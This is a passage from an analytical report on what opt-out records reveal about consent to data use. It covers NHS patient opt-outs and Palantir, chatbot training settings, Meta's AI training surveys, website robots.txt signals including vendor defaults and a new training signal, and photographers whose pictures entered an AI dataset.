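That argument has become harder to check. The National Data Guardian had reviewed an official assessment stating that only NHS staff could see identifiable information. She later learned that some suppliers' staff could see it too, in the area where the platform brings national data together. NHS England accepted that its assessment was wrong and apologised. It says these staff need access for technical purposes and act under its direction. If so, their work would not count as research or planning. *Rapid Response*, by the health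 campaign group Medact, also raises the concern that regional boards are moving GP data onto the platform.

A national opt-out does not currently keep anyone's records out of Palantir's software. If a future product used confidential information for research or planning, the organisation responsible would have to apply the opt-out unless the use was exempt.

### Refusing research to protest against a supplier

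Suppose a man reads about Palantir's immigration work and registers a national opt-out in protest. His hospital can still use Palantir's software to schedule his knee operation, and he may never find this out. Meanwhile, a university studying arthritis loses access to his records, though he has no objection to the university.

Someone who saw only the register would make the opposite mistake and count him as an opponent of medical research. The same entry could come from someone who distrusts pharmaceutical companies or fears a data leak. The register has no field for reasons, so the 60,000 entries are not evidence that support for research fell.

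Article 21 of the UK's data protection law gives people a more direct way to object to the platform. An organisation that receives an objection must stop processing the person's data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform* that by September 2026 more than 44,000 people had filed such objections through the campaign group 38 Degrees. Medact separately counts more than 85,000 patients who have complained to their hospitals.

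These objections are better evidence about the platform than opt-outs are, because they refer to it specifically, but they are still mostly evidence about its developer. The stated complaint is that Palantir's involvement undermines trust in the confidentiality of NHS data, and many of the same people might accept identical software from another supplier. The number of objections also depends on how many people 38 Degrees reached, because it organised the campaign.

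In November 2026 Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract would run until 2029. According to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), the search for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. If another supplier takes over, observers could check whether new opt-outs slow. Counting people who opt back in would be a poorer test, because people who no longer object may not bother to change their entries.

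### Foresight and the pandemic records

Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. medConfidential appears to be referring to Foresight when it describes a project that began in 2023 and became public in 2025. It says the project fed the pandemic GP dataset into an AI model, even though the NHS had promised to use that dataset only for the pandemic. According to medConfidential, the researchers justified this by saying the model would compare patients before and after Covid-19.

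The pandemic dataset excluded patients with a Type 1 opt-out but included those with only a national opt-out. In March 2025, about 3.46 million people had a national opt-out and 2.0 million had a Type 1 opt-out. Even if everyone with a Type 1 opt-out also had a national one, about 1.4 million people had only the national opt-out, which did not keep their GP records out of the dataset.

Many of those people had presumably opted out in 2021 to keep their GP records out of a national database. They may have thought they had refused this kind of use, but the NHS's rules treated their records as available. Neither being on the register nor having their data in the training set is evidence of what they thought about a predictive model. If medConfidential's account is right, people who accepted pandemic research had not agreed to a general predictive model either.

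### A higher refusal rate in Australia

Australia's My Health Record is a national electronic record that mainly supports patients' own care. The government gave people until 31 January 2019 to opt out before it created records for everyone else. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency, about 2.5 million people, or 9.9%, did so.

Australia's opt-out rate is nearly twice England's current rate, but Australians were deciding whether to have the record at all, while the English opt-out does not affect patients' care. Australians who keep the record can separately refuse its use for research and other secondary purposes. Comparing the two rates therefore reveals very little about which country is more comfortable with medical research.

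### People who think they have opted out

In the May 2026 tracker, 27% of respondents believed they had opted out, against an official rate of 5.62%. The survey covered adults throughout the UK, while the register covers patients of all ages in England, but even if no child in England had an opt-out, the adult rate would be only about 7%. Most of the people who said they had opted out were probably mistaken or thinking of some other setting.

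Women in the survey reported fewer opt-outs than men, whereas official counts have shown more opt-outs among women. So self-reports are wrong about which sex opts out more, as well as about the total.

This weakens Understanding Patient Data's finding that respondents who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data protection (64% against 52%) and more supportive of using data to improve digital tools (42% against 35%). Its wider report (Understanding Patient Data, 2026) describes opting out as an expression of agency rather than outright rejection. That may well be true, but these figures mostly describe people who are not on the register. Confident, well-informed patients may be more likely to assume that they have already opted out.

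The official rate has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out objectors who did not register. In the tracker, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out, 21% were unsure and 43% knew. If objectors were as likely to know as other people, and every objector who knew had opted out, an opt-out rate of 5.62% would mean that about 13% of people object. If only half of the objectors who knew had opted out, it would mean about 26%. According to medConfidential, almost half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules, but more people usually state such an intention than act on it.

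### What people decided after 18 hours of discussion

A public deliberation can explore reasons that a register does not record. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes a deliberation that a research agency ran for NHS England and the health department. The agency recruited 123 people in four cities, and 106 stayed to the end. Participants spent 18 hours over five workshops questioning doctors, researchers and privacy groups. The agency also spoke to 72 people from groups that such exercises often miss, and surveyed a representative sample of 2,006 people.

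Participants wanted to keep an opt-out system, but they distinguished research from planning and improving services, two purposes that the national register combines. Most of those in the workshops (77%) accepted removing the right to opt out of planning and improving services because they felt that people who use a free health service owe it something in return. They wanted to keep the right to opt out of research, mainly because companies might profit from the data, sell it on or re-identify patients.

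The workshop participants' recommendation on research does not mean that they disapproved of it, since some wanted a choice that they did not expect to use. The option to refuse seems to have been part of what made the use acceptable to them, so a low opt-out rate could depend on people knowing that they can opt out. About a quarter of participants, however, saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out.

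The 72 people in the smaller discussions were more protective of choice. They included transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse, some of whom feared that others could use even de-identified data against them. Some accepted the change for planning with safeguards, but others wanted to keep every opt-out. Tallying opinions in the workshops would give little weight to people with unusually strong reasons to refuse.

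The majority's view also calls for caution. The two organisations that commissioned the work want to use the data, and medConfidential complains that the government's engagement programme kept patients' full legal rights out of the debate and that parts of it were close to push polling. Participants became more comfortable as they learned about the benefits, which could mean that informed people approve or that the presentations persuaded them. It is hard to tell which without a second group that heard different presentations.

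Participants also wanted the NHS to remind people of their opt-out status from time to time, whichever choice they had made. Reminders would correct many people who wrongly believe they have opted out. If a reminder came with an equally easy way to change the setting, staying in would be better evidence of acceptance than it is now.

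## Opt-out settings in chatbots and social media

NHS England publishes how many patients have opted out of having their data used for research and planning. Chatbot users face a similar choice about AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic explain on their help pages how to opt out, but do not give the number of people who have done so there. Most of the evidence on how people use these settings comes from surveys and interviews.

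### How the settings work

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers they studied appear to train on consumers' chats by default, now that Anthropic has switched to an opt-out policy. They relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot because the company's privacy policies did not mention AI training. Meta's policies gave users no clear way to refuse training on their chats.

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Google (2026), the choice on three widely used chatbots works roughly as follows:

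| Chatbot | Setting | Starting position | What the company may still use when the setting is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone", under Data controls | On for personal accounts | Conversations that the user rates, and sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work |
| Claude | "Help improve our AI models", under Privacy | New users choose when they sign up | Conversations that the user rates or that safety filters flag |
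| Gemini | "Keep Activity", under Gemini Apps Activity | On for adults in March 2025 | Anonymised data from chats, and chats that Google needs for safety |

The training setting is an imperfect record of what a person contributes. If a user turns training off in ChatGPT but later gives an answer a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar effect for Claude's feedback buttons. A user who leaves training on can still exclude a conversation by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. ChatGPT also has a separate control for voice, so a user can opt out with one control and still contribute through the other.

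Opting out does not undo earlier training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only to leave new conversations out of training. Anthropic also stops using a person's stored chats in future training runs, but those chats remain in runs already started and models already trained.

Users who opt out lose more features on some services than on others. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* criticizes Gemini because people who turn off its setting also lose their long-term chat history, whereas ChatGPT users keep theirs. A Gemini user may therefore leave the setting on to keep her old chats, whatever she thinks of training.

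Companies also choose different defaults for different customers. Google (2025) switched the Gemini setting on for adults and left it off for users under 18. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found that this was typical. If a lawyer uses a business version of ChatGPT at work and a personal account at home, and never opens the settings on either, OpenAI can train only on her personal conversations. That difference comes from the company's defaults, so it does not show that she objects to training at work but approves of it at home.

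### Anthropic's change of default

When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, it used a pop-up window to ask existing users whether it could train on their chats. Users had until 8 October to accept the new terms and choose a training setting, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The change applied only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic also began keeping users' data for five years if they allowed training, compared with thirty days if they opted out.

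*Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), a guide from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on. Someone who clicked the button without reading would have accepted training along with the terms. Anthropic's help pages describe these users as choosing to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls this opt-out consent. Each description probably fits some of the users, but a record of who clicked "Accept" doesn't show which description fits which user.

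The pop-up comes closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for consent by silence than an email about a policy change would. It was hard to miss, it had a deadline, and refusing took about one extra click. The main doubt is whether people noticed that they were deciding about training as well as accepting new terms.

Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how many users followed the default, because the same people faced both versions of the setting. The estimate would be imperfect, since many people may never have seen the old setting and would have agreed if asked.

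### A survey of British chatbot users

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Nearly all had used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not mention privacy in the invitation so that it would not attract unusually private people.

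Only 15 participants (7.1%) said they had opted out of training. With this sample size, the true share among similar users could be from about 4% to 11%. Only 61 participants (28.9%) had known that they could opt out, and about three quarters of them had not done so. The paper gives this last figure as 41 out of 61, probably a misprint for 46, which matches both the stated fraction and the 15 opt-outs.

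Many participants also misunderstood what opting out does. The researchers showed them a mock-up of a typical settings screen and asked about its most likely effect:

- 54% correctly said that it would stop future training but leave what the model had already learned.
- 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from their past chats.
- 10% thought the company would carry on training on their data.

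An estimate of objection based on these figures has to account for awareness and completion, as in the formula for opt-out rates. If objectors were as likely as anyone else to know about the setting, and every objector who knew had used it, about 25% of participants would object to training. If only half of the objectors who knew had used it, the figure would be 49%. When asked directly, 26% of participants were more than slightly concerned about training, which is closer to the lower estimate, but people can object to something without worrying about it.

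Respondents' concern depended heavily on what would happen to the chats. The table shows how many chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| What happens to a user's chats | Highly concerned |
|---|---|
| The company uses them to train and improve its models | 9% |
| The company's staff read them | 25% |
| The authorities use them as evidence in a criminal investigation | 29% |
| Information from them stays in the model after the user deletes it | 30% |
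| The company sells health insights from them to advertisers | 52% |
| The company sells financial predictions from them, which affect the user's credit score | 59% |

These answers are some evidence that people distinguish between uses of the same data, a distinction that a single switch cannot record. The comparison is rough, because the last scenario mentions a specific harm and the first does not. Concern about training may also be low because people know little about it. More than three times as many participants were highly concerned that a model might retain deleted information, which is a possible consequence of training. Malki and colleagues suspect that many took "training" to mean improving an app in some general way.

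DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots do this by default. DuckDuckGo offers a rival chatbot that it advertises as private. The respondents seem less relaxed than those in the British survey, but this does not show that Americans and Britons disagree, because DuckDuckGo included people who do not use chatbots and asked about comfort instead of concern.

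Many British users protected themselves in ways that the training setting does not record. 27% had removed sensitive information from what they typed, and 31% had deleted their chat history. A woman who asks for advice about her boss without naming him or the company has withheld information, but the setting still records her as a full contributor.

### A survey of German Facebook and Instagram users

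In late May 2025, Meta began training on public posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. The privacy campaign group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 people in Germany who used either service at least once a month. *Meta KI-Training* (noyb, 2025) reports that 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, 66% did not, and 27% did not care. More women than men were opposed (76% versus 55%).

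About 40% of Instagram users said they had seen and read Meta's notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users said the same of its email. Older people remembered the email more often (48% of those over 60, compared with 21% of those 30 or under). But 73% of all respondents had heard about the AI training, which noyb attributes to media coverage.

The sponsor, noyb, had a stake in the result. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in EU data protection law that lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. Users' reasonable expectations are part of that test, so evidence that they did not know about the training or did not want it would help noyb's case. In its announcement of the results, *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), noyb calls the training unlawful and says it is considering a class action.

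The wording of the question also lowered the support figure. Respondents could choose "I want Instagram or Facebook to use my data for AI training", "I do not want" this, or "I don't care". Few people actively want a company to have their data, and the question had no option for those who merely found it acceptable. Many of them probably chose "I don't care", so up to 34% may have been willing to tolerate the training.

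The 66% is harder to explain away, because respondents without a firm view could have said they did not care. It may still be somewhat too high. The question asked about "my data" without specifying public posts, so some respondents may have been thinking of their private messages. Kobie reports in *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data* that Meta says it does not train on private messages with friends and family.

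### Two figures of 7%

The British and German surveys both found 7%, but for nearly opposite things.

| | British chatbot users | German Facebook and Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The 7% | Refused training that was normally on by default | Wanted Meta to train on their data |
| The other 93% | Had not opted out, in most cases without knowing they could | Did not want it (66%) or did not care (27%) |

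A company that cited the British figure as evidence that 93% of people accept training would be misreading silence or indifference, as would a campaigner who cited the German figure as evidence that 93% do not want it.

The surveys cannot be combined to show that 66% of people object but only 7% act, because they covered different countries, services and data. Chatbot conversations are usually private, whereas Meta was using posts that people had already made public. noyb also did not ask its respondents whether they had objected to Meta. To measure the gap between what people want and what they do, researchers would need to ask users what they want and then check the same users' settings.

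Meta could provide part of the answer by publishing the number of objections it has received, but no such figure appears to be public. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta, does not give one. The commission required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, so the commission may have better evidence than the public does.

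### The Cologne ruling

Meta has a good argument that its users could refuse without much trouble. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training, and the court dismissed the request on 23 May 2025. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), a law firm's briefing that welcomes the ruling, reports that the court found no relevant technical obstacles to objecting and thought an average user could do it easily. The court also considered six weeks after the notification long enough to make an informed decision.

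The Irish regulator lists several improvements that Meta had made by then. Meta had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps. People could also keep their posts out of training by making them private. However, Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical after the ruling.

The court held that Meta had a legitimate interest that users' rights did not override, so the company could use people's posts without their agreement. It did not hold that silent users had agreed. The Icelandic government blurred this distinction on its website, Island.is (2025), by telling users that without an objection the processing was "deemed approved". Someone could consistently accept the ruling and believe that most German users disliked the training.

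As evidence about attitudes, the ruling mainly helps to rule out a difficult process as the reason people did not object. If objecting was easy, few people would have tried and given up. The court's findings are weaker evidence about awareness, since a simple form and six weeks' notice do not help someone who missed the notification. Most respondents to noyb's survey had heard of the training, which gives Meta some support on awareness, but the survey did not measure whether they knew they could object.

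### Resignation

People may also know about a choice, dislike the practice and still do nothing, because they think refusing is pointless. Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025), in *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, explored this by interviewing 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of whom lived in the EU, about the plan Meta announced in 2024. The researchers showed participants their own posts, such as selfies and family photographs, and asked how acceptable it would be for Meta to train on each one.

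Before the interviews, 18 of the 20 interviewees did not know they could opt out, and only one had done so. Thirteen more opted out during the interviews, with the researchers' help. Their earlier inaction was poor evidence that they approved.

The final total of 14 out of 20 is a poor estimate of how many Instagram users object. The sample was small, and the researchers set out to help people exercise their data rights. Discussing what an AI system might do with participants' swimsuit photographs could also have created objections, since some participants may have had no opinion before the interview.

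Objecting was also harder in 2024 than when the Cologne court assessed the process, because Meta's form required people to explain how the processing affected them. Meta later made the explanation optional. It accepted 12 of the 13 requests that participants made during the interviews, but told one man in the EU to submit evidence that his personal information appeared in its AI's answers.

The six participants who stayed in had different reasons. Some wanted to help improve the models, and some wanted to see what Meta would do before deciding. Others did not trust Meta to honour a refusal, including one who thought the company offered the form only to comply with the rules. Meta's records would not distinguish this participant from someone who was glad to contribute.

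Few participants wanted Meta to use either all of their posts or none of them. Those who opted out would have let Meta use some posts, such as pictures of landscapes and objects, and those who wanted to help improve the models would still have withheld some, such as family pictures.

Some of the British chatbot users were also resigned. One told Malki and colleagues that even if you avoid these apps, "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Of the 151 participants who gave usable written answers, 14 expressed cynicism or distrust towards the companies. Not all of them had given up, since some became more careful about what they typed. Neither study shows how common resignation is among users in general.

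Simplifying an opt-out form does little for people who expect the company to ignore it. A developer could estimate how many such people there are by randomly giving some users the ordinary opt-out switch and others one that an independent auditor guarantees will work. Users who don't care about training would leave either switch alone, while some who had given up on opting out would use the guaranteed one. If the developer described both switches equally prominently, the difference in opt-out rates would roughly measure resignation, though it would miss people who also distrust the auditor.

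## Opt-out signals on websites

Website owners can also refuse AI training in files that any visitor can open, so outsiders can count the refusals, which they cannot do with chatbot settings. It is harder to tell who decided to refuse, because the companies that supply websites' software write many of these files for their customers.

### How a website refuses

AI developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Site owners give crawlers instructions in a plain text file called robots.txt. To ask GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, not to crawl a site, the owner writes `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site. The file only states a preference. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) contrasts such statements with active measures, such as paywalls and blocking particular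 crawlers.

Rules in robots.txt name individual crawlers, so an owner who objects to all AI training has to list every company's crawler and keep the list up to date. In September 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which are lines in robots.txt that refer to uses instead of crawlers. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* describes separate values for ordinary search results, AI answers and training, so an owner can allow search but refuse training by writing `search=yes, ai-train=no`.

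These signals can have legal force in the European Union. Under Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, even commercially, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. A machine-readable signal is one way to reserve it for online material. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. A separate article of the directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes even if the rightsholder objects.

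### Who wrote the refusals

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda traced opt-outs to whoever had set them. Lawenda took lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains from Common Crawl, a public archive that is the main source of web data for training AI models, and visited every one in October 2026; 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if its rules excluded at least one AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried a Content Signal, a tag or a written statement against AI use. Rules that excluded all crawlers did not count, because they do not mention AI.

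An opt-out was present on 45,837 sites (1.3%). The rate was 0.70% in Germany, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. If these rates are taken at face value, Czech site owners object to AI training more than five times as often as German ones.

To test that reading, Lawenda compared the files with templates from companies that supply shop software, website builders or hosting. Some of these vendors write an opt-out into every customer's file unless the customer changes it. These defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the other three. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, the most common source was a file that appeared on only one site. Site owners did not write all of these files themselves, since 43% of such files looked machine-generated.

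Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal, whether refusal or permission, that a platform sets on behalf of its users. A vendor that sets no opt-out also affects its customers, because their sites stay open to AI crawlers without the owners deciding.

The starting position of the setting made an enormous difference:

| Vendor | Opt-out at the start | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
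|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (online shops, Poland) | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (online shops) | On | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off | 0.19% |

This gap is far wider than the average of 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults. If the vendors had similar customers, Goldin and Reck's method would put the share of owners who want an opt-out anywhere between about 2% and 60%, even using the lowest Shoptet figure. But their customers differ, since a shop selling garden tools has different interests from a photographer with an online portfolio, so this range is only a rough guide.

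### The Czech opt-outs

One template, Shoptet's, produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Without it, the share of Czech sites opting out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, assuming that none of Shoptet's customers would have opted out on their own. If they had opted out as often as other Czech site owners, the rate would be about 0.9%.

Lawenda checked archived copies of the files from 25 shops. For 23 shops, the line was added between a copy from mid-August 2026 and one from the first half of September, which fits a single software release. Someone who measured Czech opt-outs in July and again in October would probably have seen the rate more than quadruple, and might have suspected that a scandal was the cause.

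The owners of those 23 shops were already on Shoptet when the line appeared, so they cannot have chosen the platform for that default. This also weakens a possible argument for treating the refusals as the owners' own, which is that people sometimes choose a service because they trust its defaults, as they might choose a bank that blocks suspicious payments.

About 1% of the shops' files using the Shoptet template had a line permitting every use, which the owner or someone acting for them must have selected. More than a third of the Czech shops had no Content Signal. Shoptet writes the line only when the setting has a value, so some of these owners may have cleared the setting, or the default may never have reached their shops.

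Platforms also explain most of the difference between countries. The Czech rate was 3.24 percentage points above the German rate, but the gap shrank to 0.33 points after adjusting for each site's platform. This comparison excludes customers of a German hosting company whose sites Lawenda could recognise only by their opt-out. The Slovak gap shrank from 2.36 to 0.38 points. The reservation rule is worded differently in Slovak and Czech copyright law, but the same shop platform serves both markets, and the two lists look much alike.

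These estimates probably overstate the platforms' role somewhat. Lawenda identified a shop's platform from its robots.txt file, so a Shoptet customer who had replaced the file counted as having no platform. Most Shoptet customers might also refuse training if asked, but nobody has surveyed them, and their preferences can't be determined from the files.

### Refusals that Common Crawl cannot record

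Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. If a site's owner blocks its crawler, CCBot, the site rarely enters the archive or appears on a list of domains made from it. A researcher who uses such a list to count refusals is therefore likely to miss many of the owners who refused.

Slovakia allowed Lawenda to measure the error, because its registry publishes every registered domain. Lawenda drew 10,000 at random, of which 7,787 responded. The Common Crawl list contained only about a quarter of those sites. That would not matter if the missing sites were like the others, but they opted out more often:

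| Type of opt-out | Sites on the list | Sites not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Does not block CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |
| Any opt-out | 2.94% | 4.78% |

The difference comes from the first row, and chance could easily explain the gap in the second. Across the whole random sample, 4.30% of sites opted out, so the list's figure of 2.94% is about a third below the true rate.

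The list also misrepresents who refuses. Vendor defaults produced 71% of the opt-outs on it, but only 30% of those in the random sample. One reason is that Cloudflare's managed robots.txt blocks CCBot. Of the 47 sampled sites whose owners had deliberately switched it on, 46 were missing from the list. Excluding vendor defaults, about 3% of Slovak sites in the random sample had an opt-out, compared with less than 1% of those on the list.

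The Czech figure of 78% may therefore be too high as an estimate for all Czech websites. Shoptet's template would still be a major source of opt-outs, but might account for less than three quarters of them. Nobody can check this with the same method, because the Czech registry does not publish its domains. Health researchers have a similar problem with patients who opt out, but a researcher studying websites can still find their robots.txt files by starting from a different list.

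### Why popular sites opt out more often

Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the world's most visited websites, made up about 1% of each national list but were 3.6 to 13 times as likely as unranked sites to have an opt-out. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% had an opt-out, compared with 0.70% of the whole German list. The gap between ranked and unranked sites remained after Lawenda accounted for country and platform. Earlier, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three AI training collections, and on 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same collections.

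A national newspaper has technical staff who know what GPTBot is, lawyers who follow the copyright cases, and an archive that an AI company might pay for. A plumber with a four-page website probably has none of these. The plumber may also choose not to block crawlers because they want chatbots to recommend the business. Popular sites also get more attention from AI developers and the press, so their owners are prompted more often to consider whether to opt out.

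Lawenda's data don't show whether the gap arises because small owners lack the means to refuse or because they don't mind, since the data contain no measure of an owner's money, skills or opinions. Popularity is a poor substitute for a measure of resources, because a small law firm can afford an expert, while a single volunteer may run a very popular fan site. Two plumbers may also have identical robots.txt files even though one has never heard of robots.txt and the other has decided that AI answers are good for trade.

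Resources do not seem to fully explain which sites opt out. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, whose study Lawenda cites, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, and that popularity alone did not explain the difference. Perhaps people who publish propaganda are happy for chatbots to learn from it. If so, their willingness to contribute is a poor sign that the use is a good one.

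### Do Not Track

Companies that receive a signal may refuse to treat a platform's default as anyone's choice. This happened with Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the user. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an American industry group, responded that its members did not have to honour a signal set by a browser's maker. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. Lawenda concludes that such a signal works only if its recipients accept it as the user's own choice.

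The advertisers were right that a request the browser sent automatically was weak evidence of what its user wanted. But users whose browsers sent no request had not chosen to be tracked either, and the advertisers tracked them anyway. If an AI developer ignores Shoptet's line because the shop owners never chose it, then to be consistent it must also admit that the owners of sites without such a line never chose to contribute.

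European copyright law gives website owners more protection than Do Not Track gave most internet users, but it has not settled whether a vendor's default counts as the rightsholder's reservation. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg accepted an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency had a contractual licence. A shop platform has a less direct connection to the people whose text and pictures its customers publish. Site owners often do not hold the rights either, so a vendor's default refusal may be two steps removed from the person who made the work.

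### The training signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the same day that it had begun building support. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, set out the design in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The site's owner writes `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would normally go, then adds the usual lines that allow or disallow parts of the site. For example, an owner could refuse training on everything except a page of press releases.

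Microsoft will start honouring the signal on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and describes the effort as voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has not endorsed the proposal. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it could still become the standard in practice because the largest search and AI companies have adopted it.

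The signal would make refusals easier to interpret in two ways. First, an owner can refuse training without singling out a company. At present, depending on the country, between 20% and 42% of sites that opt out by naming crawlers name only one operator's crawlers. The owner might dislike that company or might have copied an old list. Second, the signal distinguishes silence from agreement. According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), a file without the new line states no preference, while an "allow" line states a preference in favour of training.

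Companies may still train on sites that state no preference. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects to the proposal because he reads it as permitting training unless the owner refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive points out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms' crawlers or using Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal. Owners who expect companies to get their pages some other way may not bother to write the line.

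### What the new signal can separate

The signal covers training but not search. Cooper criticizes the lack of a matching search signal, which would have let site owners easily accept one use and refuse the other. Refusing training does not remove a site from ordinary search results at Google or Microsoft. The companies differ over grounding, which means looking up web pages to use in an answer.

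| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing training affects ordinary search results | No | No |
| Refusing training also refuses grounding | Yes, in the Gemini app and some business services | No, grounding has its own setting |
| Owners can permit the company's own AI answers but refuse grounding services for other businesses | No such option announced | Yes |
| Owners can choose which applications a trained model may serve | No | No |

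Google will treat the new line as a refusal under its existing control, Google-Extended, unless the owner has set that control separately. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended can appear in Gemini's answers and receive visitors from them. Google-Extended also covers training, so a newspaper that needs those visitors might allow it despite disliking training, and its permission would mostly reflect the value of the traffic. Site owners can separately opt out of Google's AI features in ordinary search without affecting their ordinary rankings.

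Microsoft's version would give better evidence. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that a publisher can keep its articles out of training while still letting Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, cite them, which is a form of grounding. If many owners refused training but permitted grounding, distrust of Microsoft could not be the main reason, because both uses involve giving the same pages to the same company. The most likely reason would be that grounding, unlike training, sends readers back to the site.

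Microsoft's change will also turn some old refusals into permissions. Owners have been able to refuse with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, but Microsoft will stop honoring them for this purpose on 1 March 2027. Sasson reports that if an owner has not set a new preference for a page by then, Microsoft will treat the page as open to grounding until the next time it crawls the page. An owner who refused years ago and has not changed her mind could therefore appear to have agreed.

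None of the four companies lets publishers choose between applications. Engineers at the IETF argue that publishers should express preferences about the purpose of processing instead of the tools involved, but the purposes they mention are training a model and presenting search results. As with chatbot conversations, a publisher's single answer therefore has to cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Readers also can't tell from the line whether the site's owner wrote it, because a platform can add it to every customer's file as easily as Shoptet added a line of its own.

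## Creators and language communities who license, refuse or leave

A refusal in a website's robots.txt file rarely shows who refused or what they were refusing. Photographers, authors and language communities sometimes know which platform, publisher or company wants their work for AI, and can read its terms. Their reactions are easier to interpret, although the buyer, the purpose and the price often change together, so it can be hard to tell which one they are reacting to.

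### Photographers whose pictures entered an AI dataset

Unsplash is a website where photographers post pictures that anyone may use for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset that companies could download in bulk to train AI. It did not pay the photographers or offer an opt-out, although they could delete their pictures or close their accounts. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) tracked what the photographers did until May 2023.

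Unsplash's selection method created a comparison group. Its head of data wrote a database query for nature pictures that the site's editors had featured, and the query took the first 25,000 it found. It specified no order, so the choice among eligible pictures was close to arbitrary. Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible pictures but none in it. They subtracted the change in the second group's uploads after the release from the change in the first group's. Anything that altered uploads by the same amount in both groups, such as the pandemic, should cancel out.

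The photographers in the dataset uploaded about one fewer picture a month than the comparison group's trend would predict. The table gives the estimates for all of these photographers, for those with one picture in the dataset, and for those with several.

| Photographers | Uploads per month before | Estimated effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the dataset | 2.90 | −1.06 | −37% |
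| One picture in the dataset | 1.40 | −0.31 | −22% |
| Several pictures in the dataset | 5.10 | −2.28 | −45% |

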